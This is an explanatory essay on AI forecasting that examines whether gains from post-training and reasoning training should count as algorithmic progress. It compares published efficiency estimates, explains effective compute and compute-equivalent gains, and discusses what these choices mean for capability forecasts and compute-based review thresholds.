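# Whether Post-Training Gains Should Count as Algorithmic Progress in AI Forecasting

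## What forecasters mean by algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress usually means the part of AI improvement that extra computing power does not account for. AI developers buy more chips every year, and they also learn to get a better model out of the same chips. Forecasters try to measure that learning separately, usually as a yearly factor. At a rate of 3x a year, a model of a given ability needs a third of the computing power it would have needed a year earlier.

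Published estimates of algorithmic progress in language models range from under 2x to about 60x a year. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, got about 1.6x from a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, estimates 16x to 60x for models from 2023 to 2025. The estimates differ partly because MIRI's includes gains from better data and from refinements made after the first training run. Gundlach's excludes both because the contest fixes the training data and model size and stops at the end of that run.

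Estimates also differ for reasons other than what they count. MIRI's 16x and 60x come from the same set of models and differ only in how the author averaged the trend lines. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models directly and gets estimates from 2x to 400x a year, but it calls that method quite unreliable. Forecasters still have to pick a number, and their results can depend heavily on it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI research could come to accelerate itself on a fixed stock of chips. In that model, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, more than all the other inputs together.

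### From pre-training to run time

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, with rules for combining them. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, and the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications, used to train it. Each operation is one FLOP. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimate training compute with a common rule of thumb, six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By this rule, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

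After pre-training, a model is good at continuing text but much less good at following instructions. Post-training is the further training that addresses this. Developers fine-tune the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a program rewards the good ones. Reasoning training is reinforcement learning that teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed the field and found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run. That is no longer a safe assumption. For GPT-5, OpenAI concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model, according to *AI software progress*, a page maintained by the research institute Epoch AI.

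Once a model is trained, producing each answer takes run-time compute. The people running the model can often improve its performance without changing its parameters. They can write a better prompt, give the model a calculator, wrap it in a scaffold (a program that structures its steps, tools and memory), or generate many answers and keep the best. Depending on the technique, the compute used per answer can stay the same or increase a hundredfold. Davidson and colleagues group these techniques with fine-tuning as "post-training enhancements".

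The term "post-training" has a broad and a narrow meaning. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that capability gains increasingly come from "post-training" techniques, a term they use to include spending more computing power while a model generates its output. In the narrower usage, the term covers only training. An author who says that an estimate "includes post-training" may mean either.

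### Effective compute

The standard accounting fits in one line:

E = A × C

C is training compute, and A is the factor by which methods have become more efficient since a reference date, when A equals 1. Their product, E, is effective compute, the training compute that the methods of the reference date would need to produce an equally capable model. In this scheme, capability depends only on E. If a developer trains with four times last year's compute and methods three times as efficient as last year's, effective compute grows twelvefold.

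Forecasters do not observe A directly. They measure what models can do, look up or guess how much compute went into them, and solve for the factor that makes the two fit. A therefore includes everything that compute does not explain, such as new network designs, cleaner training text, better fine-tuning recipes, practice on the test used to measure progress, and any compute mistakenly left out of C. Epoch AI defines it broadly to include algorithms, data quality and training techniques. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), calls this "software progress" and thinks "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer, because most of the gain may come from better data.

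(Readers who go to the literature should know that Tadepalli uses "effective compute" for efficiency times *run-time* compute, which tells him how many automated researchers a given stock of chips can supply. It is a different quantity with the same name.)

Anson Ho explains algorithmic progress with a graph of capability against training compute. The compute axis is logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplies compute by ten. Each set of methods gives a rising line. A better method shifts the line to the left, because every level of capability now takes less compute. A tenfold saving shifts it one full step and a threefold saving just under half a step, wherever on the line the saving occurs. The new line also shows higher capability at the same compute budget.

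This picture requires the two lines to be parallel, and they may not be. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) compared the LSTM, an older network design, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. By Anson Ho's account of their results, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. When the lines diverge like this, A has no single value. The direction of the comparison then matters too, as Ho pointed out in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024). The extra compute that 2020 methods would need to match 2024 performance may not equal the compute that 2024 methods save in matching 2020 performance.

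### The gain from a single improvement

For one improvement at a time, Davidson and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain, or CEG. Take a model trained as efficiently as possible with compute C, add the improvement, and record the performance. Then estimate C′, the compute that a model *without* the improvement would need to perform as well, again with the most efficient training run. The gain is the ratio:

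CEG = C′ / C

If the improved model performs as well as an unimproved one trained with five times the compute, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is 5. The extra compute has to go into more general pre-training, because training on examples of the tested task would measure something different.

On the graph, a CEG is the horizontal distance between the two lines at one level of performance on one benchmark (a standard test of ability). Davidson and colleagues warn against reading a CEG as a measure of overall usefulness, which is a reason not to multiply A by every CEG. They also say that each CEG applies to the model family and scale at which it was measured. A model that has learned to use a calculator might gain 5x on arithmetic and nothing on translation, whereas five times the pre-training compute would help with most tasks.

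### Yearly factors and halving times

Some authors give a yearly factor and others give the time in which the compute requirement halves. The conversion is short. If the requirement falls by a factor g each year, then after t years it stands at g⁻ᵗ of its starting value, and it reaches one half when t = ln 2 / ln g. In months:

halving time = 12 × ln 2 / ln g ≈ 8.32 / ln g

If the yearly factor g is 3, ln g is about 1.10 and the halving time is about 7.6 months; if g is 20, they are about 3.00 and 2.8 months. A halving time of h months corresponds to a yearly factor of 2^(12/h).

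| Yearly factor | Halving time | Total saving after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | 17.7 months | 2.6x |
| 3x | 7.6 months | 9x |
| 10x | 3.6 months | 100x |
| 20x | 2.8 months | 400x |
| 60x | 2.0 months | 3,600x |

Halving times make disagreement between the fastest estimates look smaller than it is. Over two years, a halving time of 2.8 months gives a 400-fold saving, while one of 2.0 months gives a 3,600-fold saving. Converting halving times to total savings is also useful at moderate speeds. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three well-known estimates with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, which give savings of 8x, 16x and about 9x over two years.

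### A measure built for image classifiers

This way of measuring algorithmic progress predates ChatGPT. In 2012, AlexNet, a neural network that sorted photographs into categories, set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) looked for the least compute that later designs needed to match AlexNet's performance. They trained a series of published networks from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and counted the compute each used until its five best guesses included the right category 79.1% of the time, as AlexNet's did. They calculated this compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images in one pass through the data and by the number of passes.

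By 2019, EfficientNet-b0 reached AlexNet's accuracy with one forty-fourth of the training compute. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the training data and half the operations per pass. Hernandez and Brown estimate that efficiency doubled every 16 months, or grew about 1.7x a year. Moore's law, the long-run trend in chips, would have given an 11x gain over the same period.

The 44x estimate is sensitive to how the networks were trained, as the paper acknowledges. AlexNet was within half a percentage point of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If training had stopped there, the estimate would have been 30x. Lowering the learning rate more smoothly in the later networks often changed their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

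Hernandez and Brown also multiplied growth in compute by growth in efficiency, as forecasters have done since. Compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and efficiency 25-fold, so they estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. They called this the more speculative part of the paper. They thought 25x was likely an underestimate, because their method only measures progress after someone has reached a capability and so misses the ingenuity that went into first reaching it.

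A fixed mark has another weakness, which Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, put into numbers. On their estimates the halving time is 7.7 months if the mark is 60% of images right at the first guess, and 0.67 months if it is 88%. Old designs can reach an easy mark with somewhat more compute but might need absurd amounts to reach a hard one. So Erdil and Besiroglu dropped the mark and fitted an equation to the published results of more than a hundred classifiers. Leaving aside a similar term for the number of training images, accuracy in their equation depends on

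a × (year − 2012) + b × ln(compute)

Dividing by b gives E = A × C again, in logarithms, with ln A growing by a/b each year. Their central values of 0.159 for a and 0.154 for b make A grow about 2.8x a year, a halving time of eight months. After repeating the fit on resampled versions of the data, they settled on nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25. The equation has no term for algorithms, so the estimate of A's growth comes from the calendar-year term, which captures anything besides compute and images that improved over time.

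This accounting worked reasonably well for image classifiers. A typical classifier had one training run and was then tested on the task it had been trained for, so there was little doubt about what belonged in C or what counted as performance. Some later classifiers were trained on extra images, which Erdil and Besiroglu could count separately as growth in data. Run-time savings were also counted separately. Hernandez and Brown noted that the compute needed to *run* a classifier of AlexNet's accuracy fell 18-fold over five years, but they left this out of the 44x because they cared more about which systems people could build than about the cost of using them.

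Language models fit the scheme badly because one model goes through several kinds of training with different objectives and is then used for thousands of tasks, with or without tools. Ho and colleagues applied the image method only to pre-training, the part most similar to the image case. They scored models on how well they predict text from Wikipedia and the standard Penn Treebank collection, and found that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. They distinguished this estimate from algorithmic progress in general because it leaves out post-training enhancements. Davidson and colleagues had remarked a few months earlier that those enhancements received little attention in the forecasting literature.

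Reasoning training then made the omission hard to ignore. In early 2026, Anson Ho reviewed his own and other people's estimates and judged that none fully captured post-training improvements, mainly because developers publish too little about how much compute post-training uses. His best guess for algorithmic progress, counting post-training compute, is around 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x.

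## Decide what the estimate is for

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. It was probably GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time, with reasoning training added. It did far better than GPT-4o on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions, although the added training probably increased training compute by less than 20%.

That last figure comes from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Anson Ho and Arden Berg. They fitted a curve of test scores against pre-training compute for OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, this gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 9x. Their central estimate across several tests and two model families is about 10x, though single comparisons range from 1x to 100x.

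Forecasters disagree about whether that 10x belongs in A, the efficiency factor. Some leave it out because o1 does something GPT-4o did not, so there is no like-for-like saving to measure. Others count it because a developer who wanted o1's scores without reasoning training would have needed ten times the compute. Still others give it a separate term. All of them could accept Ho and Berg's estimate, but they want the rate for different purposes. Much of the dispute goes away once an author says which forecast the rate is for.

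### Catch-up and frontier progress

"Algorithmic progress" can refer to two quantities. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is how quickly better methods raise the highest capability attainable with a given compute budget.

Suppose a laboratory spends 10²⁵ FLOP training the best model of the year. A year later, a rival trains an equally good model with 10²⁴ FLOP, so catch-up progress at that level was 10x. Over the same year, the first laboratory improves its methods enough that a 10²⁵ FLOP run matches what would previously have taken 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so frontier progress was 3x.

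MIRI's estimate of 16x to 60x a year is for catch-up progress, which is the easier of the two to observe because it takes only release dates, test scores and estimates of compute. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing how well last year's methods would have done with this year's budget, and usually nobody has run that test. Researchers can instead train a family of small models with the old methods and extrapolate.

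Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually larger one, is a large part of why catch-up can be faster. An early example is DistilBERT, a small copy of the language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance and took about 3% of the compute that had gone into training the original, as Ho recalls in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. A follower could therefore match BERT for roughly a thirtieth of the compute, but the technique gave nobody a model better than BERT. Ho makes the general point that if the largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation lets a smaller run approach its result without letting another run of 10²⁵ go further. (He thinks this may not hold everywhere. OpenAI's o3 could be partly a distillation of GPT-4.5.)

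Followers also have the advantage of knowing that a result can be achieved, and often roughly how. But if extra compute improves results less and less at the frontier, a better method there may be equivalent to a large increase in compute.

It is less clear whether distillation can speed up catch-up year after year. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argued that it gives a single jump when developers first adopt it, after which small models improve only as fast as the large ones they copy. Steven Byrnes, who wrote the post, replied with an example in which Alice distils an older Claude model into one with 100 billion parameters, and Bob distils a newer Claude into one with 40 billion. The two models score the same because Bob's better teacher makes up for his model's smaller size. As long as the teachers improve, the size needed for a given score keeps falling. If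 Byrnes is right, this part of catch-up progress depends on somebody continuing to pay for better teachers, and it would fade if frontier models stopped improving.

### Dating a capability

A forecaster predicting the year a model will first pass a hard mathematics test has to count post-training gains. The date depends on how good the leading model is, and gains from post-training bring it forward just as gains from pre-training do.

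Recent history suggests how much a forecast could miss by leaving out post-training gains. In Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the leading models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks rise by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and a shift of effort towards reinforcement learning, but the timing does not prove the cause. Growth in compute also raises the index, and the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Still, Ho observed in early 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which a forecaster with only a compute trend and a pre-training-only estimate would have had trouble predicting.

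How much reasoning training changes a forecast date depends on the capability being forecast. If pre-training efficiency improves 3x a year, a 10x gain from reasoning training, as would apply to mathematics, equals about 2.1 years of pre-training progress (ln 10 / ln 3). Ho and Berg found that reasoning barely helps with guessing where someone took a photograph, so the forecast date for that capability would hardly change.

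The arrival of reasoning training was also a jump, and a forecaster has to decide how to spread a jump over time. A 10x gain works out to a factor of 3.2 a year if spread over two years, or 1.6 a year if spread over five. A forecaster who extends the higher figure to 2030 assumes that every two years developers will either find something as good as reasoning training or improve reasoning training by as much again.

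### Predicting cheap reproduction

Suppose a leading laboratory builds a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. If the training compute needed to build such a model falls 3x a year, a group with a hundredth of the laboratory's compute could build one in a little over four years. At 16x a year, the lower of MIRI's two estimates, it could do so in 20 months.

This forecast needs the rate of catch-up progress, which should include gains from everything a follower can use, such as published recipes, cleaner data, post-training and the outputs of the leader's model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves distilled models out of its main estimate. Aaron Scher, who wrote MIRI's estimate, thinks this is unprincipled when measuring catch-up, because existing models will by default help to train later ones. He acknowledges that a developer can withhold access to its models, which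 would slow followers.

Reasoning training spread fast. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to matching o1 within months, with less training compute. Ho finds this less mysterious if software improves severalfold a year, especially if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation.

A follower also has to run the model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5x to 10x a year for frontier models. Part of that fall comes from competition and cheaper hardware. Without them, the estimate is about 3x a year. Neither figure is a substitute for the change in training costs, which can move in the opposite direction from the cost of running a model. When Scher compared two models from the Chinese Qwen family, the newer one scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to use because it wrote much longer answers.

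### Judging whether research could accelerate itself

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether AI systems that took over AI research could make progress faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. It counts as software nearly everything that could improve without new hardware, including network designs, training data, fine-tuning, prompts and scaffolds. This broad definition makes sense for that question because automated researchers could work on any of these.

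Measuring the rate inside that boundary is harder. Forethought starts from the pre-training estimate of Ho and colleagues, in which efficiency doubles every eight months, and calls it conservative because it omits post-training gains. An informal estimate based on the cost of running a model gives a doubling time of about four months, but that includes cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Forethought uses the midpoint of six months, which raises the yearly gain from 2.8x to 4x. This allowance for post-training is a judgement that no direct measurement supports.

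The answer is sensitive to such judgements. In the usual model, each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r, and progress accelerates if r is greater than 1. For a given history of research effort, r is proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which efficiency grows each year. Replacing 3x a year with 10x therefore multiplies r by about 2.1, enough to raise an estimate from 0.6 to about 1.3.

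But a 10x gain from reasoning training is worth less than 10x on a fixed stock of chips. Ho and Berg compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, against the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and concluded that roughly half of the gain came from the training and half from the longer thinking. The two parts multiply, so an even split of 10x is about 3.2x each. Extended thinking also made the model write 10 to 20 times as much, so the same chips could run perhaps a tenth or a twentieth as many automated researchers. The 3.2x from training takes almost no extra compute, but a forecaster has to weigh the 3.2x from longer thinking against the loss of copies.

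Past gains may also overstate what research could do without more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* starts from an estimated 22,000-fold gain in pre-training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 and can account for less than 100-fold of it at small scales. Much of the rest comes from scale-dependent methods, whose advantage grows with training compute and would stop growing if training compute did. Ho suggests that better data might avoid this limit, for instance if automated researchers built better practice environments for reinforcement learning, but he does not know how far that could go. The gains that matter for this forecast are those that more research could repeat on the same chips, and it is not yet clear how many of those remain in reasoning training.

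### Setting a review threshold

Some proposals for AI regulation would require safety tests for any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. Forethought warns that rapid software progress would make such thresholds outdated. A policy could compensate by lowering the threshold each year, but someone would have to choose the rate.

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and pre-training efficiency improves 3x a year. After one year, the regulator lowers the threshold to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy informally estimates that post-training adds another 3x. If that is right and the two gains multiply, the same capability takes only 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Models trained with between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would then escape review, despite being as capable as the ones the regulator meant to catch.

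Even a correct rate would miss improvements to a model that has already passed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives an example in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening essay of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. The evaluation organisation METR tested versions of GPT-4, all from the same pre-training run, on tasks that require a model to act over many steps. The base model scored 5%, the version with its release post-training scored 20%, and by mid-2024 better post-training, tools and scaffolds had raised the score to nearly 40%.

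So a safety policy should count gains from post-training, including those from tools. It should use the high end of the range if missing a review would do more harm than running an unnecessary one. Reasoning training should trigger a new review even when it adds less than 20% to a model's training compute. The rate can help decide when to test again, but it can't replace the test.

### The case for leaving post-training out

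Byrnes sorts improvements in language models since 2018 into five groups. The first is changes to the core learning algorithm. Leaving aside the Transformer and a correction to the balance of model size and data, he thinks these have improved efficiency by perhaps 10x in total, or about 30% a year. The second is methods that let a model handle long documents, which he thinks are very important but can't quantify. The third is optimization for particular hardware, which has a ceiling because a chip cannot exceed its full capacity. The fourth is better data, including distillation. The fifth is changes that are "not really quantifiable" as efficiency: reinforcement learning from human feedback (in which people's preferences supply the reward), reasoning training, the ability to handle images and other media, and tools.

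He does not argue for that label at length, but there is a decent argument for it. An efficiency gain is a ratio between two ways of getting the same result. OpenAI made ChatGPT by training GPT-3.5 to hold an informative conversation and giving it a convenient interface, and Forethought asks how anyone could measure the progress in that. More text prediction might never have produced the same product. Ho and Berg concede that their own method has a similar problem. When a compute-equivalent gain is very large, the pre-training run on the other side of the ratio may be impossible because there is not enough data in the world for it.

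The boundary also suits Byrnes's question, which is whether researchers, once they set out to do something, quickly get close to the most efficient way of doing it. He cares about this because it bears on how suddenly some future kind of AI might improve, and he says he has no particular interest in forecasting language models. He excludes changes of approach that amount to doing something different, and reasoning training is plausibly one of them.

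Byrnes told a commenter that two well-known estimates do not cover these methods, and that he did not mean to play the methods down. Ho and colleagues measured text prediction, and Byrnes thinks that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was describing other improvements when he wrote about yearly gains of about 4x. The commenter agreed about Amodei, who discusses reinforcement learning separately, as a change of paradigm.

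This accurately describes what those estimates measured, but it would be a poor guide to when language models will reach some new capability. Forethought thinks capability improvements may have mattered more than efficiency improvements, and that most of AI's growing economic importance has come from systems doing new things. A forecaster who used only Byrnes's 30% a year would leave out much of what has made models useful, and this omission gets worse as developers move effort out of pre-training.

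### The case for counting it

The commenter's main objection was that gains from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can be expressed as efficiency gains, because a much smaller model with these methods can match a larger one without them on benchmarks. If a developer can get the same score from either reasoning training or ten times the pre-training compute, it is hard to see why the compute saved by reasoning training shouldn't count when compute saved by better pre-training does. The argument is strongest when the larger run is feasible, as a tenfold increase often is.

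Scher had a similar exchange with a critic who said his estimate might be too high, partly because reasoning training had spread. Scher asked how this differed from complaining that later models were more likely to use the Transformer, which everyone accepts as algorithmic progress. He suggested a possible answer, and the critic agreed. Training compute used to be a fair proxy for the total resources needed to get a result, but it no longer is for reasoning models, because they also use more compute each time they answer.

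They still disagreed about how much this matters because they had different purposes in mind, and each can be right about their own case. Scher was thinking mainly of catastrophic misuse, where one success may be enough and the cost of running the model is small compared with the harm. The critic thought it better to look at the hardest tasks that are currently worth paying for, where running costs do make a difference.

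A single inclusive rate hides the differences between pre-training gains and reasoning gains. A tenfold gain in pre-training efficiency would help with most of what a model does and would not make its answers longer. Reasoning training gives a 10x gain on some mathematics and science tests, but the model costs more to run. About 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement. The gain also varies among the tests where reasoning training helps. One Claude model gained four times as much on a mathematics test as on GPQA Diamond.

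The ceilings may also differ. In August 2025 Ho and Berg expected high returns from reasoning for at least another year, mostly in fields such as mathematics and programming where a program can check the answer. They left open how well the gains would carry over to other work. Someone who sees only "10x a year" cannot tell how much of it depends on the gains carrying over.

### The case for separate terms

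In 2024, before o1 came out, Aschenbrenner treated base-model and post-training gains as separate kinds of algorithmic progress. He called methods that produce a better base model "algorithmic efficiencies" and estimated their gains at about half an order of magnitude (3.2x) a year. He put reinforcement learning from human feedback, step-by-step prompting, scaffolds, tools, longer context and other post-training improvements under "unhobbling", meaning the removal of obvious obstacles to using abilities a model already has.

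This lets a forecaster choose the terms that suit the question. Someone predicting cheap reproduction can use them all, while Byrnes can use only the first. The weakness is that a term may lack a number, as one does in Aschenbrenner's own arithmetic. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, he counted 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude of compute and 1 to 2 of algorithmic efficiencies, for a total of 4.5 to 6, "plus major 'unhobbling' gains." He thought those gains were hard to put on the same scale but roughly as large as the others. If they matched only the efficiencies, his total leaves out a factor of 10 to 100.

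The terms can be hard to separate. Aschenbrenner describes longer context as in effect a large gain in compute efficiency but still classes it as unhobbling, whereas Byrnes puts it in its own group. "Unhobbling" also suggests that the model already had the ability. That is plausible when the gain comes from a calculator or a better prompt, but the commenter on Byrnes's post thought reasoning training had made things possible that were far beyond GPT-4.

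Nor do the terms move independently. Ho suspects that reasoning training would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, so the post-training gain depends partly on how good pre-training has become. Data complicates things further, since the problems that developers write for reinforcement learning would be useless without the method, and the method would be useless without problems. (Beren Millidge, another researcher, would give data its own term.)

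Measuring the terms separately requires pairs of models that differ only in post-training. Ho and Berg mostly paired GPT-4o with OpenAI's reasoning models, though o3 may have had a different base. For the two Claude models, they had to assume that the newer one was the older one plus reasoning training, because Anthropic had said only that it was an "upgraded version". Estimating a yearly rate would require a series of such pairs and the compute spent on each. Ho's table lists three post-training estimates: 5x to 30x for typical single innovations, about 10x for early reasoning models, and Anthropic's 3x a year. Only the last is a rate, and Anthropic gives no reasoning for it.

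## Choose the measure of performance

After deciding what the rate is for, an estimator has to choose a measure of performance, and that choice often determines whether post-training gains count before anyone has argued about it. Ho and colleagues excluded post-training enhancements from their 2024 estimate by definition. But they also measured performance by how well models predict text, and giving a model a calculator or a round of reasoning training would barely have changed that measure. Benchmark scores, by contrast, come from finished models, so the data include post-training gains whether the estimator wants them or not.

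### Predicting text and passing tests

Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text. At each point in a passage it has not seen before, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it assigns a probability p to the token that actually follows, its loss on that token is −ln p, which is 0.69 when p is 50% and 3.0 when p is 5%. The model's loss is the average over all the tokens in the passage.

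A loss test measures how well a model predicts each next token of a fixed passage, so the model cannot write out the long reasoning that reasoning training teaches. It also cannot call a calculator or be given a prompt, since the passage takes the prompt's place. Training a model to answer questions might even make it slightly worse at predicting an encyclopaedia article, because good answers don't read like encyclopaedia articles.

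A benchmark score reflects the whole released model, including its post-training, as well as the prompt the tester chose and how long the tester let the model think. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts models on a common scale of ability, and every model that set a new record on that scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Scores also go up when a developer trains on problems much like the ones in the test, which few people would call algorithmic progress.

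Progress can look slower when measured by loss alone than when post-training gains are included. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, by Eli Lifland, reports informal guesses by Anson Ho. Ho thought that efficiency measured purely by loss had improved somewhat less than 3x a year over the previous two or three years. Yet he put software's share of all AI progress at about 50%, against 35% on Epoch AI's website, and Lifland understood post-training to be the main reason for the higher number. Lifland's own guess was 55%, or about 6.3x a year. Those two figures imply that compute was growing about 4.5x a year. At that pace, Ho's 50% share implies that software progress was also about 4.5x a year, which is consistent with his lower estimate for loss because the two estimates use different measures.

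### A rate from text prediction

Ho and colleagues gathered results for more than 400 language models from about 200 papers, and tested 25 models themselves. For 231 models they had everything the analysis needed, namely a prediction score, a publication date, the number of parameters (N) and the amount of training text (D). They then fitted an equation of this form:

loss = a / (N × e^(gt))^α + b / (D × e^(ht))^β

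Here t is time in years, and α and β set how quickly loss falls as models and datasets grow. The rates of algorithmic progress, g and h, describe how much more effective each parameter and each token becomes every year, as if the model and its dataset had grown. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate g + h, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (g + h) years.

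The team tried about 90 versions of the equation and preferred one that did well at predicting models left out of the fit. That version gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a factor of 2.7x per year, with an interval from 1.8x to 6.3x. Most people round the 2.7x to 3x.

That interval now looks too narrow. Using updated data, Ho's 2026 survey for Epoch AI gives the same central estimate with an interval of 1.5x to 64x. Nearly every other central estimate in the literature falls within that range.

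### Rates from benchmark scores

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets round this by joining 38 benchmarks together. It takes 1,324 scores from 179 models and finds the set of abilities and difficulties that best reproduces them, on the assumption that a model scores 50% when its ability equals a benchmark's difficulty and that scores follow an S-shaped curve on either side. Neither dates nor compute enter at this stage. They come in afterwards, in a second equation:

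S = k × ln C + b

S is a model's ability on the common scale and C is its training compute. The slope k is how much ability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The paper estimates k from families of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Three families had enough data: Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Their average slope is 0.168. With that slope, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

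The estimate therefore depends heavily on the slopes of three families with four models each. LLaMA 2's slope alone would give 4x a year, and LLaMA 3.1's would give 20x. If added compute raises ability less, better methods must account for more of the improvement. The paper does not explain why LLaMA 3.1 is so different. Across the three families, the confidence intervals run from 1x to 50x.

The paper tries other methods on the same collection of scores. A plain regression of ability on compute and release date gives 20x, with an interval of 7x to 40x, though compute and methods improved together, so their effects are hard to separate. Taking the slope from all models at once, instead of within families, gives 2.7x when following the most capable models and 3.5x when following those with the best methods. According to the paper, these two estimates are probably too low, because they attribute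 to compute some gains that came from methods improving at the same time. Finally, the paper takes narrow bands of ability and tracks the least compute anyone had used to reach each band. The median is about 10x, and single bands range from 2x to 400x.

So an estimator can get a central figure anywhere from 2.7x to 20x without changing the benchmarks. That gap is wider than the differences at issue in many disputes about post-training.

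### A rate from the length of tasks

METR measures a model's time horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked back from the growth of this horizon to a rate of algorithmic progress. They assume that the horizon depends only on effective compute, which gives

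growth of ln A = (growth of ln horizon) / γ − growth of ln C

where γ is how strongly the horizon responds to compute when methods stay the same. Their estimate is about 0.454, so doubling the compute lengthens the horizon by about 37%.

Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, so its natural logarithm grew by 1.19 a year. Dividing by 0.454 gives yearly growth of 2.62 in the logarithm of effective compute. If training compute grew 4x a year, it accounts for 1.39 of that, and the remaining 1.23 corresponds to methods improving 3.4x a year. Using the actual data instead of these rough figures, Whitfill and colleagues get 1.265, or about 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2x to 37x.

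They point out that their estimate, unlike that of Ho and colleagues, includes post-training and measures something economically meaningful. They also advise caution, because γ comes from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They inferred the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks and measured the Llama horizons directly, but less carefully than METR normally does.

The result also depends heavily on the period measured. METR saw signs that the doubling time had shortened to about four months in 2024. With that doubling time and everything else unchanged, the same rough calculation gives about 24x a year instead of 3.4x.

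### Lines through the most efficient models

In his analysis for MIRI, Aaron Scher used estimates of training compute from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of score levels (5, 10, 15 and so on), he listed the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through their compute over time. The slope of the line is the rate of catch-up progress at that level. The models he used date from March 2023 to September 2025.

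Twelve levels had enough models to fit a line. The median slope is 16x a year, and the unweighted geometric mean is 30x. Scher's 57x, which he rounds to 60x, is a weighted average. He chose the weights himself, mostly to favour levels where more models determined the line. He gave no weight to levels 50, 55 and 60, where the line ran through only two models and the rates were 2x, 11x and 6x.

The estimate for the level of 45 was almost 30,000x a year. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach that level, and it used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI estimates reached the same level with far less. Nobody had improved the state of the art that much in a week. The slope stays very steep even without Grok 3, but leaving out this level lowers the average from 57x to about 25x.

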